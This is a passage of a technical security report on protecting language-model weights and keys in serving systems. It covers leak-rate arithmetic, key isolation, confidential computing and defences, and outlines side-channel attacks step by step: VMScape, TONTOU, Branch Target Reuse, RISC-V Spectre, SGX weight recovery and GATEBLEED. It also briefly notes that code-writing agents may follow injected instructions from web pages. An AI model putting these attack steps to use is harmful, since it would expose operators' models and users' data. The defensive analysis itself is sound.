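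| Transfer | The weights, on the PCIe link between CPU and GPU | The GPU driver, and any device that can observe the link |
| Serving | The weights in GPU memory, and any copies left in CPU memory | The GPU driver and all kernels in the same GPU context; for leftover copies, the same code as during decryption |

Encryption at rest protects the weights only until the loader decrypts them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the decrypted weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. The GPU multiplies ordinary numbers, so it needs the weights in plaintext. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size.

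The choice between file and disk encryption affects how much plaintext remains in CPU memory. If the loader decrypts an encrypted file, the kernel's file cache, which keeps recently read files in spare memory, contains only the encrypted version. With disk encryption, the kernel decrypts the data as the loader reads it, so the cache fills with plaintext weights. The disk key also stays in memory while the disk is in use, sometimes outside the customer's virtual machine. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reports that the VMScape attack leaked disk-encryption keys at 32 bytes per second from the host program that manages a virtual machine.

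Once the model is running, the serving process no longer needs the decryption key, the storage credential or a copy in CPU memory of weights that are already on the GPU, and it never needs other customers' models. The operator can move or erase all of these. The weights on the GPU have to stay, and so does any part of the model that runs on the CPU, such as the embedding table in many programs that run models locally.

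### How long would a leak take?

*Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes a Spectre v2 attack that reads Linux kernel memory at 8 bytes per second. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives an expected rate of 5.7 kilobytes per second for the same attack on one Intel core design. The figures may measure different things, perhaps the complete attack in the first case and only its leaking step in the second, so the next table uses both.

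| Data | At 8 bytes per second | At 5.7 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte key | 4 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
| A 100 MB adapter | 145 days | 4.9 hours |
| One of 80 equal layers (1.75 GB) | 6.9 years | 3.6 days |
| The weights rounded to 4 bits (35 GB) | 139 years | 71 days |
| All the weights (140 GB) | 555 years | 284 days |

These times hold only if the data stays in CPU memory throughout, because the attack reads CPU memory. If the server erases its CPU copy after a five-minute load, an attacker can read only 1.7 MB of weights, even at the faster rate.

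Errors make large thefts harder still. At the 95% accuracy that Hertogh and colleagues reached on ordinary Linux, a single reading of a 32-byte key has a 19% chance (0.95^32) of being entirely correct if errors are independent. The attacker can read the key again and test each candidate by trying to decrypt the start of the model file. A single reading of the weights would contain 7 billion wrong bytes, and the attacker has no comparable test for an individual weight. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, one wrong byte can turn 0.01 into a number with more than 30 digits. Reading all the weights three times to correct errors would take more than two years at the faster rate.

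The attacker also has to find the data. Searching 64 GB of memory for a key at 8 bytes per second would take about 250 years, so attackers follow pointers from known structures instead. VUSec's researchers found a password hash this way. Hertogh and colleagues knew that Nginx keeps its private key at a fixed place in its memory, and note that recognisable markers around the key would have helped them find it if they had not known this. Weights are easier to recognise because, as Jain and colleagues explain, they fill large continuous regions in a predictable order.

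Part of a model can be valuable too. One layer isn't a working model, but an adapter may contain everything a company added to a public model. An attacker could also divide the work among servers running the same model, because they have identical copies of the weights. If 100 such servers each leaked a different part from CPU memory, the 284 days would shrink to less than three.

This arithmetic does not apply to an attacker who runs code inside the server. They could send the weights out over a 10-gigabit network connection in about two minutes. An attacker who leaks both the key and the storage credential can also download the encrypted file and decrypt it. Operators should therefore protect these small secrets first.

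### Keeping the key away from request-handling code

The following measures come from other kinds of software or from proposals for other hardware. There are no well-known tests of them on model loaders.

A separate process can hold the key while the model loads:

1. The key process identifies itself to the key-management service and receives the key for one model.
2. It decrypts the file piece by piece into memory that it shares with the loader.
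3. The loader copies each piece to the GPU and reuses the shared memory for the next.
4. The key process overwrites the key and exits. The server then starts accepting requests.

A Spectre v1 gadget in the request-handling code can read only its own process's memory, which never contained the key. The storage credential stays with the loader, so a leak from one process doesn't reveal both secrets. If each customer's model has its own key and credential, a leak exposes only one model.

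The kernel can still reach the key process's memory, so a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor may expose the key. The key process could keep the key in pages that Linux's secret memfd feature removes from the kernel's own mappings. But an attacker who takes over the loader during loading doesn't need the key, because the decrypted weights pass through the loader.

Some keys have to stay in memory, such as the TLS key a server uses for every new connection. OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, encrypts its private keys when it isn't using them, with an encryption key derived from a 16-kilobyte block of random data called a prekey. In an article by The Hacker News (2019), OpenSSH developer Damien Miller explains that an attacker must recover the whole prekey accurately, and that the error rates of attacks at the time made this unlikely.

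At 95% accuracy, one reading of all 16,384 bytes would almost certainly contain hundreds of errors, but an attacker could read the prekey 11 times and take the most common value for each byte. If the errors are random, this gives about a 90% chance of getting every byte right. At 8 bytes per second, the 11 readings take a little over six hours. Replacing the prekey every hour would force an attacker at that speed to start again, but at 5.7 kilobytes per second the readings take 32 seconds. According to a July 2025 message in the GnuPG mailing list's *security model* discussion, OpenSSH also keeps the pointers to the prekey and the encrypted key side by side, so an attacker who finds one pointer can find the other.

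### Hardware key stores, short-lived keys and erasure

A hardware key store is a separate device or part of a chip that uses a key without revealing it to software. Most are too slow to decrypt 140 GB of weights, so each model file usually has its own key, and the device uses a master key to decrypt only the file's key. The file's key enters CPU memory while the model loads, but the master key never does.

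*Tessera* (2026) proposes a design that avoids this for edge accelerators, which are AI chips in small devices that share memory with the CPU. The manufacturer stores a private key in fuses on the chip, and the model's developer encrypts the weights with a separate session key. A secure part of the chip places the session key directly in the registers of a decryption engine between main memory and the accelerator, so the session key never enters shared memory and the weights stay encrypted there. Data-centre GPUs would need new hardware to work this way.

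Even a perfect key store can't distinguish the loader's own requests from those of an attacker who controls the loader. Such an attacker can't copy the master key but can use it for as long as they have access.

Short lifetimes protect credentials better than they protect decryption keys. If a storage credential expires 15 minutes after the server starts, an attacker who steals it the next day can't use it to download the weights. An expired decryption key still decrypts any copy of the file that the attacker already has, even if the operator has since encrypted the stored file again with a new key.

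A short lifetime also gives an attacker less time to find the secret. In the attack on Google Cloud, after the earlier searches, it took about another 18 minutes to find the right program inside the victim's virtual machine. A key that exists for only five minutes might be gone by then. But an attacker who can crash the server, for instance with one of the indexing bugs described earlier, can make it reload the model and fetch the key again.

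Erasure means overwriting secrets before returning their memory to the system. openSUSE's *File openssh-bsc1139398-rowhammer-hardening.patch of Package openssh.29884* shows that OpenSSH does this with both the encrypted key and the prekey. A model loader that decrypts through one 1-GB buffer has to clear only that buffer, instead of the 140 GB it would have to clear if it decrypted the whole model first.

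The loader can't directly overwrite copies that other software made, such as plaintext in the kernel's file cache, in crash reports, or in temporary objects that Python has released. Erasure also forces a restarted server to fetch and decrypt the model again. Operators can keep the weights in CPU memory to make restarts faster, but this leaves them where an attacker might read them.

### Confidential computing

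Confidential computing, which GIFT-CC uses to protect users' conversations, can also protect weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current setup in which Intel's TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the host never has. The GPU starts in a matching protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the links between CPU and GPU and between GPUs.

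The hardware also provides attestation, a signed report of the software loaded at launch. A key-management service can check this report and release the model's key only to a machine running the approved loader. *Amulet* (2025) uses the same principle on users' own devices, where the key goes directly into protected memory after attestation.

This protects the weights at stages where the earlier measures can't, but sources disagree about whether newer GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 doesn't and that its successor, the B100, does. The paper didn't test a B100, because no cloud provider offered one in confidential mode at the time. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested the related B300 and say that access controls, not encryption, protect its memory. Jain and colleagues say the same about both generations. The later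 accounts are more convincing. If they are right, someone who can probe the hardware might still read the weights.

CloakLM, built by Jain and colleagues, makes such captures harder to use by shuffling the weights and scattering them across GPU memory. The server keeps the map needed to find them, and an attacker who can read that map can undo the shuffling. The system needs no new hardware, but its stated goal is to make attacks more difficult, not to guarantee secrecy.

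The overhead of confidential computing depends on how often data crosses between the CPU and the GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at less than 7% for an eight-billion-parameter model and almost zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Wang, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, measured losses of 13–27% in most of their throughput tests on the B300, but only 1.1% when requests arrived at a limited rate. Calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed, but each copy from CPU to GPU took about 330 microseconds to set up, and copies that normally overlap had to wait for one another.

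Software changes can recover much of the lost performance. Turning off one vLLM scheduling option removed 57% of the slowdown in one test. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential mode. Most of these figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of exact percentages.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses that protection has to cover the whole path, from encrypting prompts before they enter the system to delivering encrypted outputs. Yin and Wang found a gap in this protection on the B300, where a tenant using several GPUs can't verify the host software that controls the switch between them. Confidential computing also doesn't protect against flaws in the server's own code. A missing bounds check or a Spectre v1 gadget inside the protected virtual machine can still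 let an attacker read whatever the server can read.

Confidential computing also requires recent hardware. The Intel machines in the Google Cloud attack predate TDX, and NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the H100. Operators of older machines have to rely on key separation, erasure and their cloud provider's defences.

### Recovering weights from page accesses

Encrypted memory can still leak information through the pattern of accesses to it. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program in an encrypted region called an enclave. The attacker controlled the operating system but couldn't read the enclave. A tool called SGX-Step let the attacker interrupt the enclave after every instruction and record which 4-KiB memory pages it used.

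The attacked network was small, predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs, and ran in TensorFlow Microlite, a machine-learning library for small devices. Its first layer had 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias (a constant added to the weighted inputs), making 1,200 secret numbers. Each neuron applied an exponential activation function to its total. For totals above 88.72168, the result is too large to represent, so the function returns after fewer instructions.

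Suppose a neuron has one input, an unknown weight and no bias. The attacker tries different inputs, halving the possible range each time, until they find the value at which the function starts returning early. If that input is 3.2164, the weight is:

88.72168 / 3.2164 ≈ 27.58

For a neuron with 11 weights and a bias, the attacker finds 12 such points and solves 12 equations. Using 20 queries per input per weight requires 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 runs of the network, plus some for calibration. With that many queries, the average error for the first layer was below 1%, but a few weights were much less accurate. The largest error was about 560 times the average, though five more queries per search reduced it almost eighteenfold.

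Spielman and colleagues recovered only partial information about deeper layers, whose inputs an attacker can't choose freely. They didn't test transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Even if the method worked on every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, it would need 1.4 trillion queries, at 20 per parameter. The attack also relies on observing code on the CPU, while large models normally calculate their activation functions on the GPU, so it is more relevant to small models running in enclaves. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can interrupt and observe virtual machines protected by Intel TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV, in similar ways.

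### Code with fixed access patterns

In the SGX attack, the secret weights affected which branch the program took, and therefore which instructions and pages it used. A secret-dependent branch has the same effect as a secret-dependent index, and Intel tells enclave developers to avoid both. Every access was valid, so a bounds mask wouldn't have helped.

The remedy is constant-time programming, which keeps secrets from affecting memory addresses or branches. An exponential function can do the full calculation for every input, then use branch-free arithmetic to select that result or the special value for very large inputs. To look up a secret index in a 256-entry table, a program can read every entry and use masks to keep only the one it needs.

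Reading a whole table is practical when it has 256 entries, but too slow when it is large. For the embedding table in the earlier examples, the program would have to read about a gigabyte per token, which takes roughly 10 milliseconds at 100 gigabytes per second. Activation functions are easier to fix because they need little or no table data. Many fast libraries already use vector instructions, which apply the same operations to several numbers at once and usually avoid branches.

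Spielman and colleagues found that this protection was mostly accidental. PyTorch's sigmoid function leaked, while TensorFlow's didn't. In TensorFlow Microlite, the simpler ReLU function was safe with the default compiler settings but gained a branch that leaked information when they turned optimisation off. PyTorch's softmax function was safe only if the library detected that the processor supported certain vector instructions. Inside an enclave, the library typically has to get this information from the untrusted operating system, so an attacker could supply false information and make the library use the leaky version.

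Developers need to check the compiled code and choose the version in advance. Fixed addresses may not be enough, because some floating-point instructions take longer for certain values. Limiting the range of inputs and the number of queries would slow the attack. A newer Intel feature, AEX-Notify, makes it harder to interrupt an enclave after every instruction, but it doesn't hide which pages the enclave uses.

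## Which attacks get past these defences on unfixed processors?

A mask protects a lookup only if the processor runs the mask before it reads the row. A Spectre v2 attack can skip the mask by making the processor briefly run code from a point the attacker chose, such as just after the mask. Researchers published three attacks of this kind in 2025 and 2026, and all three worked with the standard defences switched on. Software defences also fall short on processors that lack the instructions they need, and against leaks that don't involve an out-of-range read.

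### Jumping past the mask

Programs often compute the destination of a jump while they run. A serving engine might store the addresses of two functions, one for 16-bit weights and one for 8-bit weights, then call the one the loaded model needs. Before that address arrives from memory, the processor predicts it using the branch target buffer, a table of where recent jumps went, and starts running the code at the predicted address. It predicts function returns using the return stack buffer, a list of the addresses that follow recent calls.

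An attacker who can plant false entries in these structures could attack a masked lookup in the compressed embedding table like this:

1. The attacker finds the place in the victim's code where the mask ends and the read of the table begins.
2. They train the predictor to expect that a jump elsewhere in the victim leads to this place.
3. They make the victim reach that jump while the register that the read uses as its index holds a number they chose.
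4. The processor jumps to the read, fetches a secret byte and looks it up in the codebook, which leaves a trace in the cache.
5. The real destination arrives, and the processor discards the work.

A correct mask fails when the processor skips it. Padding doesn't help either, because the unmasked index can be any number. Speculative load hardening (SLH) fails in the same way. *Triosecuris* (2026) gives an example in which the attacker steers a mispredicted call to the instruction just after the one that updates the misprediction flag, so the flag doesn't record the misprediction, even in a program protected by Ultimate SLH.

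Defences against Spectre v2 therefore act on the predictor. Intel's enhanced IBRS stops predictions trained by ordinary programs from steering the kernel. The indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB) erases stored predictions. Retpolines, a compiler technique, turn computed jumps into returns and set a harmless prediction just before each one. Trujillo and Yan report in *TONTOU* that AMD's fix for the Retbleed attack failed against a later attack, Inception. AMD then introduced Safe RET to stop Inception, but Trujillo and Yan have now bypassed it.

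### VMScape and the host's disk key

VMScape starts inside a virtual machine and attacks QEMU, the ordinary host program that supplies the machine's virtual disks and network cards. Processor makers had separated the guest's predictions from the host's, but researchers at ETH Zurich found the separation incomplete.

According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the attack works on all AMD Zen processors and on older Intel ones with the host's default settings. On a Zen 4 chip, it read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second. Finding and copying a disk-encryption key took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). Newer Intel chips keep the branch target buffer separate for host and guest, but gaps in that protection may leave them open to a related attack.

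Each virtual machine normally has its own QEMU process, so VMScape lets a tenant read secrets the host holds for that tenant's machine, but doesn't directly expose other tenants' memory. This still matters if the people who run code in the virtual machine aren't supposed to have the disk key, for instance because the disk holds a model they may use but not copy.

Linux now flushes the branch predictor when control passes from a guest to QEMU. The slowdown should depend on how often that happens. A model server that controls its GPU and network card directly switches to QEMU less often than one that sends every disk and network request through QEMU.

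Moving the key from QEMU to a separate process would also help, because the attack reads only QEMU's memory. Removing guest memory from the kernel's direct map wouldn't protect the key.

### TONTOU and the gap after the cleanup

Any defence that cleans the predictor leaves some time before the next jump uses it. Trujillo and Yan named their attack after this gap between the "time of neutralization" and the "time of use". On AMD's Zen 2 processors, Safe RET puts a harmless address on the return stack just before each return in the kernel. Only two instructions remain after that, and they normally take tens of nanoseconds.

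The attacker needs to run an ordinary program on the same Linux machine, with no special privileges:

1. The program sets a fast timer and repeatedly makes a system call. A second thread on the same core pushes Safe RET's instructions out of the cache, so that they take longer to load and the gap lasts longer.
2. The kernel handles the call and reaches a return. Safe RET puts the harmless address on the return stack.
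3. The timer goes off before the return runs, and the processor switches to the kernel's interrupt handler. The attacker has already planted false predictions there with the Inception technique, and these put the attacker's chosen address on the return stack.
4. The handler finishes. The kernel's return now sends the processor to a disclosure gadget, with two registers under the attacker's control.

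With the chosen system call, the interrupt arrived in the gap with the right register contents about 2% of the time. Reading one byte also required two gadgets from the Linux kernel, because one revealed only the upper five bits and the other supplied the lower three.

Using all eight cores of the test machine, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. It first had to find where Linux had placed the kernel in memory, which took about nine minutes and succeeded in all ten attempts. In a separate test, it found the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes each on average.

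At that rate, an attacker can read a 32-byte key in six seconds. If errors are independent, a single reading has only a 7% chance of being entirely correct. The errors slow the attacker down but give the key little protection, because taking five readings in 29 seconds and choosing the most common value for each byte raises the chance to at least 86%.

AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, though nobody has demonstrated the full attack on Zen 3 or Zen 4, and attributes the problem to how Linux implements Safe RET. Clubic reports that an AMD engineer's patch reached the maintained Linux kernels on 6 August 2026, the day AMD published its bulletin. Distributions took longer to release fixes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68480 kernel* (2026) shows the first fix for its enterprise system on 1 September, and fixes for older supported versions were still arriving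 in October.

Intel decided not to add a defence. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) describes the behaviour as related to attacks that its existing guidance covers, and says the company has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan reply that this guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings don't stop the attack.

The evidence for Intel chips is weaker than for Zen 2. Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions on two Intel generations, Cascade Lake Refresh and Arrow Lake, but only in a kernel module they had written themselves. A full attack would need a disclosure gadget at an address that the kernel already jumps to, and control over the registers the gadget uses. Earlier researchers found such a gadget in Linux 6.6, so a determined attacker might meet these requirements, and Intel's decision would then no longer be reasonable.

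A repair for Intel chips is also less obvious. Their predictor uses a history of recent jumps, and clearing that history after every interrupt would make it identical each time, so the attacker could more easily predict which entry the processor will use. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that acts as a barrier for this history, and Trujillo and Yan expect it to work as described.

### Branch Target Reuse and leftover predictions

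A just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns a program into machine code while the program runs. Browsers use one for JavaScript, and Linux uses one for BPF programs. When a JIT compiler deletes some code and puts new code in the same place, the processor runs the new code correctly but may keep old predictions about where to jump. VUSec exploited this in the attack it calls Branch Target Reuse, published in September 2026:

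1. The attacker asks the kernel to compile a small filter and makes the processor jump to an address inside it.
2. They remove the filter, and the kernel frees its memory.
3. They have the kernel compile a different filter in the same place.
4. The old prediction sends the processor to the old address, which may now be in the middle of an instruction. From there, the same bytes mean different instructions, which the attacker has chosen.

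The new filter still contains the kernel's masks for BPF arrays, but the processor can start after them or run bytes that no longer form a mask. Linux's constant blinding defence scrambles the numbers in a filter so that an attacker can't hide instructions there. IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* explains that the researchers hid instructions in the filter's jump distances instead.

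The attacker must already be able to run an unprivileged program on the machine. Linuxiac points out that turning off unprivileged access to eBPF, the modern form of BPF, doesn't prevent the attack, which uses the older classic BPF. Linux still needs classic BPF for network filters and for seccomp, which Docker and Chrome rely on to limit the system calls a program can make. All the Intel, AMD and Arm processors that VUSec tested keep stale predictions, but the complete Linux attack works only on Intel.

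IlSoftware.it reports that the attack recovered the administrator's password hash in an average of three minutes on Intel's Raptor Cove cores and five minutes on Lion Cove. Press reports disagree about the leakage rate. One figure is about 8 bytes per second, but TechRadar reports 5.7 kilobytes per second on Raptor Cove and 5.4 on Lion Cove.

The lower figure might cover the whole attack and the higher one only its leaking step, but IlSoftware.it applies the lower figure to the leaking channel. The total times don't show which rate is right either. Three minutes at 8 bytes per second yields 1,440 bytes, enough for a hash of about 100 bytes and a short search. At the higher rate, the attacker could have read a megabyte. Since the difference is unexplained, an operator should assume the faster rate when deciding how long a secret may stay in memory.

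Linux was patched in July 2026, before the attack became public. According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, the kernel now flushes the predictor when it allocates memory for compiled BPF code, and makes it harder to hide instructions in a filter. These changes should slow a model server very little, because it seldom installs new filters.

VUSec speculatively skipped a sandbox check in GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages, but GraalVM's housekeeping erased the false predictions before the attack could finish. Oracle chose a different fix for GraalVM, which now places compiled code at random locations. In Firefox, VUSec reached data speculatively but didn't build a full attack. Mozilla considered flushing the predictor but chose to work on site isolation instead, so that a successful leak would expose less.

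### When the flush itself fails

Flushing the predictor can leave some predictions behind if the processor's microcode has a bug. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, was able to attack one program from another on Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores because a microcode bug made IBPB leave some return predictions in place. VUSec's *Training Solo* (2025) describes further IBPB failures, which Intel also fixed with microcode updates.

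*Training Solo* also showed that perfect separation between programs wouldn't be enough. In its attacks, the victim's own code mistrains the predictor, so no false entry has to cross from one program to another. Flushing the predictor on entry to the kernel removes earlier entries, but the kernel can create new harmful predictions afterwards.

Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues argue that repairs have been too specific to one attack or one chip. They point out that all Spectre v2-style attacks need a secret that the misdirected code can reach. Their two proposed defences, Register Hiding and ShadowCFI, use only software to limit what that code can reach.

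Unmapping pages that hold keys should also protect them against TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse. Both attacks read memory through the kernel's mappings, so they could not read a key in a page that the kernel has unmapped, regardless of where the processor jumped.

### RISC-V chips without the usual instructions

In August 2026, researchers from CISPA and KU Leuven reported that three commercial processor designs based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, are vulnerable to all the main forms of Spectre. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) names them as SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920. On the C910, the researchers read arbitrary Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Reading a 32-byte key at that rate would take a tenth of a second, and reading 140 GB of weights would take 13 years.

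Some defences should carry over to RISC-V. The Linux mask is ordinary arithmetic that a compiler can produce for any processor, so it should work against Spectre v1 on these chips if they don't predict values. Padding doesn't depend on the processor either. But the lfence instruction and the IBPB command are specific to x86, and the CSDB instruction is specific to Arm, so defences that need a barrier or a flush require a RISC-V equivalent.

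Many companies design their own RISC-V processors, so code that clears one company's predictor may do nothing on another's. SC Media also mentions that RISC-V lacks introspection interfaces, which software uses to identify a processor's features. On x86, Linux identifies the processor and switches on the defences it needs. Without that information, the kernel has to either use defences that may be unnecessary or leave out some that are needed.

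Arm processors also needed their own defence against Spectre v2. *Switchpoline* replaces computed jumps in Arm programs with comparisons and jumps to fixed addresses. The processor can still mispredict a comparison, but it can then jump only to one of the listed destinations. *Switchpoline* uses ordinary instructions, so someone could probably adapt it to RISC-V, although every program would need recompiling.

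Linux developers have accepted some patches for the RISC-V flaws, and both companies are working on the problem. Few model servers run on these chips, but a defence tested on Intel may not protect an operator who adopts them for small devices or cheaper hosts.

### GATEBLEED and an accelerator's power saving

A leak can also occur when every index is valid and every prediction is correct. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found one, described in *GATEBLEED*, in Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplication unit in the cores of Intel's server processors since the fourth Xeon generation. The processor saves power by switching off parts of the unit when no program is using it, so the next multiplication has to wait for them to restart.

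Kalyanapu and colleagues found that the time for one multiplication rises in five stages the longer the unit has been idle. It takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully on, then 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. Fixing the processor's speed, disabling its sleep states or turning off the second hardware thread didn't remove the differences.

An attacker on the same core can use this to learn whether a model has just used the unit:

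1. The attacker waits until AMX has powered down.
2. The model processes an input. Whether it uses AMX again depends on a private value, such as how confident the model is.
3. The attacker times one AMX multiplication of their own. If it is fast, the model used the unit recently.

This matters for early-exit models, which stop after a few layers if they are already confident. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early exit suggests that the input was in the training set. The attack identified training examples correctly 81% of the time for an early-exit transformer and 99.72% for an early-exit image classifier. It also worked on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its component networks, called experts. The attack identified the expert selected in every case tested.

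These results depend on a model whose workload varies with its input. If all experts are the same size and the same number run for every token, the pattern of AMX use should reveal much less. Kalyanapu and colleagues also list more than a dozen potential leaks in popular machine-learning libraries. ggml, the library behind llama.cpp, uses AMX only when it processes more than one item at once, so AMX use reveals something about the batch size.

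Some versions work remotely. For the early-exit transformer, the timing difference between a training example and any other input reached about 500,000 cycles, or 170 microseconds at 3 gigahertz. This is about 1,700 times the cache timing difference that a remote Spectre attacker has to measure. If response times vary by a millisecond, as in the earlier example, an attacker could detect the transformer's difference with about 36 measurements, compared with 100 million for the cache difference.

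A remote Spectre v1 attack can use the same effect to leak data. Kalyanapu and colleagues leaked 0.067 bits per second over a busy network. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take a little over an hour. They assumed that the server's code contained a gadget in which a secret determines whether the processor speculatively uses AMX. Masking the untrusted index would stop this attack, because it begins with an ordinary out-of-range read.

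Masking doesn't stop the membership attack, which involves no out-of-bounds read. Padding and unmapping don't help either, just as they didn't against the recovery of weights from an SGX enclave. Flushing the predictor also fails because the attack relies on the unit's power state, which isn't stored in the predictor.

Kalyanapu and colleagues say the most practical fix is to power AMX off whenever the processor switches between programs. This raises power consumption by 2% to 12%, depending on how often the processor switches. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that addresses the most serious variants.

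Powering the unit off hides one program's use of it from other programs, but a remote client can still detect an early exit from the shorter response time. To prevent this, the server would have to delay early answers until they take as long as the others, which loses the faster responses.

### What still helps against each attack

| Attack | Masks and padding | Unmapping secrets | Flushing the predictor | Separate hardware |
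|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape | No | Only if the secret is moved out of QEMU | Yes, and patched Linux does so | Yes |
| TONTOU on Zen 2 | No | Yes, for pages the kernel can't reach | Possible at every kernel entry, but slow | Yes |
| Branch Target Reuse on Linux | No | Yes, for pages the kernel can't reach | Yes, and patched Linux does so | Yes |
| Spectre on RISC-V | Against Spectre v1 only | Yes, for pages the vulnerable code can't reach | Only if the chip provides a way | Yes |
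| GATEBLEED membership attack | No | No | No | Only against attackers on the same core |

Separate hardware keeps the attacker's code off the machine that holds the secrets, but the operator pays for extra machines and can't use their idle capacity for other tenants. The kernel patches are much cheaper, but each one blocks only a known route of attack. Trujillo and Yan say that flushing the predictor at every kernel entry would carry a large performance penalty, so it makes little sense where AMD's patch is available.

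### When only the operator's code runs

Most of these attacks require more than an account on a model's API. For VMScape, the attacker must be able to run untrusted code in a local virtual machine, according to SecurityWeek. For TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse, the attacker must run a program on the host. The attacker also needs suitable gadgets and several uninterrupted minutes. Clubic says an ordinary user is far more likely to encounter ransomware than a side-channel attack.

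This is a good argument for a server that runs only its operator's code on a dedicated machine. Its clients can send token numbers but can't set timers, install filters or measure the cache. GATEBLEED's remote attacks are the main exception, and they need either a model whose running time depends on private decisions or a suitable Spectre gadget.

The argument also holds only if clients can't use a request to run their own code. The vLLM and llama.cpp flaws described earlier might let them. An attacker who takes over the serving process can read its memory without exploiting speculative execution. On an unpatched machine, they could then use TONTOU or Branch Target Reuse to read what that process can't, such as a key in a separate process. An operator who isolates keys this way therefore still needs the kernel patches.

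### Custom kernels, plug-ins and agent-written code

Some serving systems run outsiders' code by design. None of the attacks above targeted such a system, so the following table is inferred from how the attacks work.

| What outsiders supply | Where it runs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels only | On the GPU, started by the operator's program | Out-of-bounds access on the GPU, but none of these CPU attacks |
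| A native plug-in | In the server's process | Direct reads of that process's memory; TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse against the kernel |
| A JavaScript or WebAssembly plug-in | In a sandbox with a JIT compiler | Spectre v1 inside the process; possibly Branch Target Reuse |
| Agent-written code in a container | In a process on the host's kernel | TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse |
| Agent-written code in a virtual machine | In a guest | VMScape, and L1TF Reloaded on older Intel chips |

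Running a customer's GPU kernel is safer than it might seem if the operator accepts no other code from the customer. But customers often also supply a Python or C++ program that runs on the CPU, where it prepares the data and starts the kernel.

Outsiders who write code can include their own disclosure gadget instead of searching the server for one. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes building a reliable gadget as the usual difficulty with Spectre in JavaScript, and lists several researchers who have done it. One gadget let an attacker use any 32-bit index relative to an array, which covers 4 GiB if each entry is one byte. Another attack used WebAssembly in Firefox to steal login tokens from web applications.

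The closest commercial comparison is Cloudflare Workers, which also runs outsiders' code. Researchers found that its production version of Dynamic Process Isolation, which moves suspicious programs into separate processes, was insufficient. The Hacker News reports that Cloudflare has since improved it and added two more layers of defence, including a processor feature that blocks access to parts of a process's own memory. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years.

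Code written by an agent needs the same caution. An operator may trust the model that writes it, but the model may be following instructions from a web page or a customer's document. A container doesn't provide enough separation on an unpatched machine, because programs inside it use the host's kernel.

Limits on a sandbox help somewhat. A five-minute limit would have cut off VMScape and TONTOU as demonstrated, but not an average run of Branch Target Reuse on Raptor Cove. An attacker can continue in a later session on the same host, however, because Linux keeps the kernel at the same addresses until the host reboots. Restricting the sandbox to one core would slow TONTOU to about 0.7 bytes per second, if the work divides evenly among the eight cores it used. Refusing requests to install filters would block the Linux version of Branch Target Reuse.

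Separate hardware costs less for agent-written programs than for tenants who each need a copy of a model. These programs usually don't need a GPU, so an operator can run them on inexpensive machines that hold no weights, no other users' prompts and no long-lived credentials.
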